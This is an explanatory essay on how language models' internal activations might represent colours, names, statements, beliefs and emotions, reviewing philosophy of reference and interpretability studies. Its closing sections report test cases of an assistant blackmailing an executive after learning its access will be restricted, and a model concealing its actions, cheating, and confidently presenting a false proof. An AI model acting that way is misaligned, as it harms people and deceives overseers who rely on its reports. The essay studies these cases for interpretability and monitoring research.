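In *Neural coding* (2019), Brette answered a large set of commentaries. De-Wit and colleagues suggested asking what the brain can decode, instead of what the experimenter can. Brette replied that the brain doesn't literally decode anything, since it never turns its own activity back into degrees or decibels. Lehky and Sereno proposed that the meaning lies in relations among the patterns themselves, which would need no outside reference. Brette answered that it is an observer who notices the relations between the patterns. Huetz and colleagues pointed out that stimulating the auditory nerve makes people hear sounds. Brette had never denied that neural activity has effects, only that it works like a message passed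 along a chain of readers. Mirski and Bickhard supported him on this point, arguing that an encoding needs an interpreter who already knows what it encodes, and that explaining that knowledge by further encodings leads to an infinite regress.

Brette is right that being able to decode red from a pattern doesn't show that the pattern represents red. His argument is less convincing as a case against patterns having any content. As Clark argued for the itch, a code can be useful without anything that reads it. Brette himself accepts representation in a looser sense. A cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes towards the source, so its behaviour depends on a position that no current sound indicates. He also thought neural codes are too unstructured to represent relations. That seems true of a single firing rate, but the grid of people and relations in Llama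 3 has structure, and disturbing it makes the model's answers worse.

### What the pattern is for

Many philosophers add a history to the causal account. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept earlier animals with hearts alive. A frog has a neuron that fires at small moving things, and frogs still have it because it helped their ancestors catch flies. On this theory, called teleosemantics, the neuron stands for flies, and the frog makes an error when a pellet sets it off. Coelho Mollo and Millière combine the two ideas. On their view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the state because it carries that information, and evolution or learning selected the state for doing so.

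What the "red" direction stands for then depends on the stage of training. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the direction survives because it helps predict what people write. This favours the third reading, and "red" is the correct prediction for the beetle. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can sometimes select for more than this. There are many more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation.

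Their main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict moves from transcripts of Othello games. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that the model's activations had directions for whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This is good evidence that the model uses the state of the board. But the moves and the rules completely determine that state, so Othello has no case like the misreported beetle, where the texts and the facts disagree.

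Post-training brings in the facts more directly. In one common method, people choose the more accurate of two answers, and developers adjust the model to prefer answers like the chosen one. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states survive this process because they track the world. Applying "red" to the beetle would then be an error. But that seems to depend on what the judges check. Training selects for the colour if they look at a beetle, but it selects for agreement with writers again if they rely on the same books that misled everyone else.

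Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model's states are about anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because quite simple animals have states that represent things. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that a model derives its connection with the world from its raters. A frog with a faulty detector goes hungry, whereas a model with a faulty one gets a low mark from a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection runs through people but deny that this makes it any less real, and the uranium example supports them.

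Their theory has an odd consequence, which they accept. Suppose someone sets a new model's weights at random and, by coincidence, gets exactly the weights of a trained one. This "Swamp LLM" would give the same answers and respond the same way to every intervention, but none of its states would represent anything, because nothing selected them. If that is right, researchers can't establish what a pattern refers to from the network alone, and also need to know how it was trained.

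Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya doubt that a history of selection is enough to make a state represent something. The intestines evolved to sense food and push it along, but they also push along things that aren't food, and it would be strange to say they had mistaken those things for food. The two authors propose that a state represents something only if the system can, at least in principle, discover that it was wrong. Suppose a network labels a young face with painted wrinkles "old". If the network registers only wrinkles, it has made no mistake by its own standard. A language model that called the beetle red, read a careful correction and withdrew the claim would come closer to meeting this condition, though it might only be following the most recent text.

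### Matching shapes

Structure can also fix reference. A dot on a map can stand for Paris because its distances from the other dots match the distances between Paris and other cities. Colour vectors might stand for colours in the same way, if the vector for red lies closer to the vector for orange than to the one for green. A vector in the wrong place, such as one for crimson between those for blue and green, would be an error.

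The distances between vectors may be consistent with several ways of matching the vectors to hues. If six hues are spaced evenly around a circle, rotating the circle by any multiple of 60 degrees or reflecting it leaves every distance unchanged. This gives 6 × 2 = 12 equally good matches, and any one vector could stand for any of the six hues. If some other means fixes which vector stands for red, two matches remain, and fixing the vector for its neighbour yellow as well leaves one. The similarities among real colours are less regular, which should also rule out many of the matches.

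Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment of this sort from 2022. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few colour words with their RGB values, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows, and asked for the values of other colour words. The right answers depend on what the colours are like, not just on which words tend to occur together.

Structure is most useful as evidence against the first reading of "red". Black and white often appear together in texts but look very different. If the vectors match how colours look, even where this conflicts with how often their names occur together, they represent more than patterns of word use. But writers also describe how colours look, and a model could learn the whole arrangement from their descriptions. A good match therefore doesn't show whether a vector refers to the colour itself or to whatever writers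 call by its name.

### Borrowing reference from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply Kripke's account of names to the words a model produces, not the vectors inside it. In their example, a logic student named Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from a sentence that wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still says something about Peano, because a chain of speakers connects his use of the name to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would say nothing, because no such chain connects their marks to him. The words in a model's training texts have the same kind of history as Luke's, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the model's words may refer too. They present this as a reply to one sceptical argument, not as proof that the words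 refer.

On this account, "red" refers to the colour, and the sentence about the beetle is false. Other writers' use of the word explains how it got its reference, but those writers are not part of what it refers to, just as Luke is talking about Peano and not about whoever people call Peano. The account easily allows for error, because reference doesn't depend on the speaker being right about anything.

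Extending this from words to directions needs a further argument, because people pass on words, not activation vectors. A direction could inherit a word's reference if its function is to produce and respond to that word. But some patterns match no word, such as the points between Wednesday and Thursday that Llama 3.1 can use, and no community has used those patterns to refer to anything. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a model's contents may be "alien", dividing up the world differently from human concepts.

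In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended the view that AI systems' words refer. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Cappelen and Dever thought the standard accounts of reference were too biased towards humans to apply to AI without revision. Mandelkern and Linzen see less need to revise them.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't fix its reference by itself. Everyone who ever used "water" in the presence of H2O was also in the presence of oxygen, so the word traces back to both, and something else must explain why it refers to H2O and not oxygen. Deferring to chemists doesn't settle what the word refers to, because chemists mean slightly different things by "water" depending on whether an experiment is sensitive to isotopes. The argument also applies to "red", since everything that led people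 to use the word was also coloured and had a surface.

Selection during training can partly fix what a pattern refers to. A direction that is active for anything coloured doesn't help a model tell red things from green ones, so training would favour one that is active only for red things. This gives philosophers who appeal to selection an answer to Ostertag that causal history alone doesn't provide.

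Ostertag also points out that Kripke never relied on causes alone. Kripke thought that someone who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the same objection to Mandelkern and Linzen. Whether a language model can have such an intention is an open question, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge, and some philosophers deny that speakers need one. In 2025, Koch used a causal theory inspired by Kripke to argue that models can use names and words for kinds with their usual reference. Green rejected this and proposed an account based on J. L. Austin's work, and Koch defended the causal theory in reply.

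### What pictures add

Researchers can run better tests on a model that also takes images. If the "red" direction becomes active for a photograph of a tomato without any text, it doesn't stand for the word. Researchers could then show the model an unlabelled photograph of the brown beetle. If the direction stays inactive for the photograph but is active for the beetle's name, the most natural conclusion is that it stands for the colour and that the model has a false belief, or something like one, about the beetle.

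Pictures also bring an ambiguity between red surfaces and red pixels. A white wall under a red lamp produces red pixels, and a red car at dusk may produce dark grey ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that taking images as input isn't enough for a network to represent anything beyond patterns of pixels. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with their captions, and they see no clear pressure in that task to track the world itself. Other models, such as Flamingo, attach an image encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such a system has only whatever reference the language model already had.

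This may be too strict about CLIP. People write captions about cars, not pixels, so a model that relied on pixels alone would often fail to match the car at dusk with "a red car". Still, Coelho Mollo and Millière have a stronger example in recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects images and instructions to actions. A robot that relies on pixels alone will fetch the wrong cup when the light changes, so its training should favour patterns that track the surface.

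### The same activity for different objects

Names have a further problem because they have to pick out one particular thing. Barkasi and Openshaw, in *Perceiving objects the brain does not represent*, develop an idea that Pylyshyn suggested in 2007. Suppose you are looking at a red square that turns blue at the exact moment another red square takes its place. The neurons that signal "red and square together" keep firing, and their signal is still correct because there is still a red square. The activity was about the first square's features and is now about the second's. It represents that redness and squareness occur together, but not which object has them.

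Barkasi and Openshaw say that a pattern represents a particular object only if a change in that object can make the pattern wrong. They illustrate this with pieces of popcorn placed on a table to stand for basketball players. If someone moves a player's piece to the left when that player ran to the right, the piece misrepresents the player, even if a teammate did run to the left. The neurons would meet this condition if the visual system used their activity to follow the first square, because "red" would become false when that square turned blue. Since people can follow only four or five things at once, Barkasi and Openshaw conclude that we often see objects our brains don't represent. That conclusion is more controversial, partly because psychologists disagree about what tracking experiments measure, but the example of the squares doesn't depend on it.

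The reference of an index vector in a language model also depends on who wrote the sentence. Suppose two people each send the same model the sentence "Alice lives in Paris", and each has a different friend in mind. The activations will be identical, including the index on "Alice". The index functions as a name in both conversations, but it refers to a different woman in each. If one of the friends has since moved to Lyon, the answer "Paris" will be false in one conversation and true in the other. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments involved no real Alice, but swapping the indices still changed the model's answers.

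## Decoding whole statements from activations

An index for Greg and a feature direction for "nurse" are together enough to represent that Greg is a nurse. If researchers could find both in a network's activations and tell that they belong together, they could list the statements the network represents, even without knowing exactly what fixes the reference of each part. They would learn more from such a list than from a list of active features. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, which could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

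### Checking statements about a story

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, made an early attempt to decode whole statements from the activations of two language models, BART and T5. Some of their texts listed the coloured liquids in seven beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others came from a text-based game in which a player moves objects around. The researchers trained a probe to classify a statement, such as "the first beaker has 2 green", as true, false or unknown, given the activations at the words for the beaker or object concerned.

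With T5, the probe got every statement right for 75.5 per cent of beakers, compared with 62.7 per cent for a baseline that assumed the instructions had changed nothing. In the game, it got everything right for 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8 per cent for the best baseline. The activations therefore contained information about some of the consequences of the events, beyond the opening description. But the probe got all seven beakers in a text right only 14.3 per cent of the time, which is about what one would expect if it had an independent 75.5 per cent chance of getting each beaker right.

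This kind of probe can only check statements that somebody supplies. Fifty names and 50 countries give 2,500 possible statements about who lives where, and each new relation adds thousands more. Detecting the 100 words separately and then working out which belong together would take much less work.

### Building statements from their parts

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) decoded whole statements from the activations of a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Each of their texts describes two people, giving each person's name, country, occupation and favourite food.

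The method first detects the words. To find a direction for "nurse", the researchers averaged the activations for nurses and subtracted the average over all occupations. At each token, the probe picks the occupation whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or none if every dot product is below a threshold. Similar probes detect names, countries and foods. For "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes produce a list of two names and two occupations, which doesn't show who does which job.

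The next step is to find the part of the activations that links each name to the right occupation. Earlier work on binding IDs had shown how to swap two people's indices, but not how a person's index resembles that of the matching country. To find out, Feng and colleagues first erased the pairing in texts about two people and two countries by moving both people's indices to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries. The model could then do no better than chance at matching people to countries. Next, they nudged one person's activation in a direction x and the matching country's in a direction y, with the other pair nudged in the opposite directions, and measured the average probability of the right answer, F(x, y).

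Without any nudges, F is 0.5. Nudging only the people shouldn't help, because the two countries' indices are still the same. The researchers therefore used the second derivative of F with respect to x and y to find pairs of directions that help in combination. They kept the 50 most important of the 5,120 dimensions and called them the binding subspace. When they swapped two people's activations within this subspace, the model swapped the people's countries. This also worked in texts about three people, although they had used only texts about two to find the subspace.

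The last step is to attach each occupation, country and food to the name whose activation is most similar to its own within the subspace. Suppose the subspace had only two dimensions, and the activations in it were as follows. The table shows their dot products:

| | Greg (2, 0.5) | Laura (0.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse (1.8, 0.6) | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| physicist (0.4, 1.9) | 1.75 | 4.0 |

"Nurse" goes with Greg and "physicist" with Laura, so the method outputs WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). (The actual measure also gives more weight to the more important dimensions.)

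### Accuracy, and answers that differ from the decoded statements

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences. They tested them on new template sentences, on short stories that another language model had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. Each text contains six facts. The score is the number of correct statements decoded, divided by the number of different statements in the decoded list and the true list together. One wrong pairing among six therefore gives 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact directly:

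| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes decoded all six facts correctly for 97 per cent of the template texts, 55 per cent of the stories and 26 per cent of the Spanish stories. Some errors came from the word probes. In Spanish, for example, the food probe found the right set of foods only 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the score on template sentences fell to 0.33. Someone who recognised every word but attached everything to one person would also score 0.33, with three correct statements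 out of nine different ones.

The instruction "Always answer the opposite" hardly affected the decoded statements. This is a fairly easy test, because a model has to register what a text states before it can contradict it. Training the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts is a harder test, because it changes the weights. After this training, the model's answers were always wrong, but most of the decoded statements were still right. However, the probes got all six facts right for only 9 per cent of texts, down from 26 per cent, so the training had damaged the decoding too.

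Gender stereotypes also affected the probes. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, the person in Singapore is male, and the person in Canada is female. A biased model might answer that the CEO is male. Feng and colleagues found that decoding the pairing from activations gave considerably less biased results than asking the model, though they still favoured stereotypes. Part of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model pairs a gender with an occupation, and a probe that reads the pairing accurately will reproduce that part.

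The method works only when researchers have listed all the names, countries, occupations and foods in advance, between 14 and 60 of each. It infers the relation from the kind of word, so if Greg was born in Peru and lives in Italy, it can only output that he lives in both. It could decode "Greg married a nurse" as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). It could do the same with "Greg is not a nurse", because its output cannot express "not". In a text about three people, the similarity measure failed to separate the second person clearly from the third.

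### When there is no running record

The facts in these texts never change. Tang and colleagues used texts in which they do, and found no running record of which objects were in which boxes. They also tested cases where a model's crude method of removing objects gives the wrong result. In one kind of text, a hat is in Box 3 and an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out of its answer 84 per cent of the time, and the larger Llama 3.1 did so 49 per cent of the time. When two boxes each held a pill and the instruction removed one, CodeLlama wrongly left out the other 56 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.1 did so 27 per cent of the time.

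A decoder that reported a hat in Box 3 would match the text but poorly predict what these models were about to answer. Feng and colleagues scored their decoded statements against the text, which is reasonable for detecting false answers. But agreement with the text is the wrong standard for finding out what a model represents when the model has misunderstood the text.

Even a correct statement in the activations may have no effect. After CodeLlama read "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect at both "jar" and "2" that the jar was no longer in that box. Erasing this information at "jar" often made CodeLlama include the jar in its answer again, but erasing it at "2" did not. The statement decoded at "2" was therefore true, but the model wasn't using it to leave out the jar.

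The 2021 results were more encouraging partly because of how the models process text. When BART and T5 process their input, they can use later words as well as earlier ones, so the activation at a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to the beaker afterwards. In CodeLlama, each activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the activation at a box's first mention can't reflect later changes to the box. A decoder for such a model would have to collect the relevant facts from many places and update them itself, and the resulting list might describe the boxes better than anything the model had computed.

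### From statements to beliefs

Chalmers calls the wider project propositional interpretability. It aims to interpret an AI system in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He proposes the challenge of building a "thought logging" system that would record these attitudes as they occur. The log for a chess program might include its goal of winning, the 80 per cent probability it assigns to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and then its goal of making that move.

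A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or it is Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most important ones.

Chalmers regards propositional probes as a suggestive step, but a decoded statement supplies only the content of an attitude. A model might believe the content, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. His simplest example of a system with more than one attitude is a thermostat, which can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70. Someone who found the two numbers inside the device could work out which was the goal by changing them. Raising the 60 to 65 would make the heating run for less time, while raising the 70 to 75 would make it run for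 longer.

Language models probably need a test of this kind too. Propositional probes detect a name, an occupation and a similarity between them, so they might well output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) for "Greg is a nurse", "Suppose Greg is a nurse" and "Laura wrongly thinks Greg is a nurse". The information needed to distinguish these cases may still be in the activations, since Llama 3 can answer questions about what characters in a story believe. But the probes don't extract it, and the texts used to test them contained only plain assertions.

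Goals are even harder to decode. Researchers can train a probe for a fact about a board game by labeling examples with the state of the board, but they have no such record of a model's goals. A feature for sycophancy, for example, becomes active when Claude flatters someone. Chalmers notes that this could reflect a tendency to flatter, without the model having flattery as a goal or even using the concept.

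Even probes for belief are disputed. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods of detecting from a model's activations whether it believes a statement. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a classifier on statements labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had searched without labels for a direction that could be used to classify a statement and its negation oppositely. Levinstein and Herrmann found that both methods failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to negated ones.

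Their failures with negation can be explained if activations contain two directions related to truth. Suppose one number in an activation tracks truth, while another tracks truth in plain statements and its opposite in negated ones:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated statement | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

A probe trained only on plain statements will learn the direction (1, 2), which gives 5 for true statements and −5 for false ones. For negated statements it gives −3 for true ones and 3 for false ones, so it misclassifies all of them. A probe trained on both kinds would learn (1, 0) and classify every statement correctly. In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported a two-dimensional arrangement roughly like this in several language models, and used it to build a probe that handles negation.

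Levinstein and Herrmann also had a conceptual objection, which this repair doesn't answer. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be tracking something that usually goes with truth, such as being widely believed. The brown beetle that everyone calls red raises the same difficulty. In later work, they proposed that a representation counts as a belief to the extent that it is accurate and coherent, works the same way across subjects, and affects what the model does. The last condition helps most in telling belief from other attitudes. If a model believes that Greg is a nurse, this should affect its answers throughout a conversation, whereas a supposition should stop affecting them once it is over.

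### Whose distress?

Suppose researchers find a direction that is more active when a text involves distress, and its activity also increases while a model is failing at a task. The increase could be evidence that the model itself is in something like distress, but the direction supplies only a predicate, and its subject could instead be the user or a character in a story.

Researchers have looked for emotions in several kinds of text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) studies emotions that a model infers from a description of someone's situation, while *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces how a model produces text that expresses an emotion. Inferring an emotion and expressing one may not involve the same directions. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person descriptions for its main comparisons because earlier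 work had found that role-play and first-person writing can shift the direction.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined most directly whose emotion the activations represent. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations for its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then measured the activity of these vectors in other texts.

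In one test, an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails. Kyle, an executive who is having an affair, begs a colleague to keep it secret, and the "desperate" vector rises sharply. It rises again when the assistant learns that Kyle is about to restrict its access, and it is high as the assistant decides to blackmail him. The same vector is therefore active for Kyle's desperation and for whatever is happening in the assistant's reasoning. (This was an earlier version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the test.)

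Emotion vectors also differ between the user's words and the assistant's reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that a caring assistant would answer with a different emotion from the user's, such as one from a user who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The vectors at the end of the message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The vectors just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional tone well, with a correlation of 0.87.

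However, the emotion does not always belong to whoever is speaking. In another message, a user feels great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was higher on the user's words than when the dose was 1,000 milligrams. The user isn't terrified, so the vector seems to reflect how dangerous the situation is.

When a text mentions two people with different emotions, the model can track which emotion belongs to whom. If one friend is calm and the other is not, a later "her" that refers to the calm friend reactivates the "calm" vector in the later layers. The model seems to retrieve the emotion through the person, much as it retrieves a drink or a country through an index.

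Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for vectors specific to the assistant. In conversations where the human and the assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, they found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to the first, for the other participant's. Both sets changed little when the researchers swapped the roles or replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The vectors therefore work more like "I" and "you", which refer to different people as the speaker changes, than like names. Each vector also combines "I" or "you" with an emotion, as if "I am afraid" and "you are afraid" were separate predicates.

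If the assistant had a lasting mood, we might expect some pattern of activity to persist while it discussed other things. The researchers trained a probe to recognise a character's emotion even when the character hid it or talked about something else. With 15 emotions to choose from, the probe was right 39 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation. But in ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages without clear emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training texts. A lasting state might still exist in a form this probe couldn't detect, or the model might work out the emotion from earlier text when needed.

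Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a similar arrangement of emotions in a model that had never learned to play an assistant, so the arrangement doesn't depend on the model representing one. As in people's ratings, the main difference was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Hollowell also found that when a text contained the word for an emotion, that emotion's vector peaked on the word only 6.1 per cent of the time, which is a reason to be careful with the labels.

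Anthropic used emotion vectors as evidence about welfare in its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, a tool the model needed returned no output in 847 attempts. The "frustrated" vector peaked early and the "desperate" vector rose gradually, while the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". In another case, the model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved. The "desperate" vector fell when the model settled for a trivial case, and the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as it confidently presented an incorrect proof.

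Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that such vectors may track situations, such as having few options left, that people happen to describe in emotional terms. On this view, the "desperate" vector fell because the model had found something it could do. Peiris notes that strengthening this vector in Sonnet 4.5 made the model cheat more on tasks without making it sound desperate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since desperate people can also act calmly. The better part of the argument is a test based on episodes in which Mythos concealed what it was doing. Anthropic had studied these episodes with a sparse autoencoder but had not reported the emotion vectors for them. If features for concealment were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, monitoring emotions would miss that kind of misbehaviour.

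Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening the "desperate" emotion vector throughout the blackmail test made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it rarer. But a novelist who imagines a desperate character will also have that character do desperate things, and the researchers themselves compare the assistant to a character that the model is writing. Decoding Feels(Assistant, desperate) would supply the missing subject, but the decoded statement would still be one that the model represents about the assistant. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, suggest looking for more than an effect on the output, because emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation. They find that Claude's emotion vectors change what it writes without producing this kind of reorganisation.
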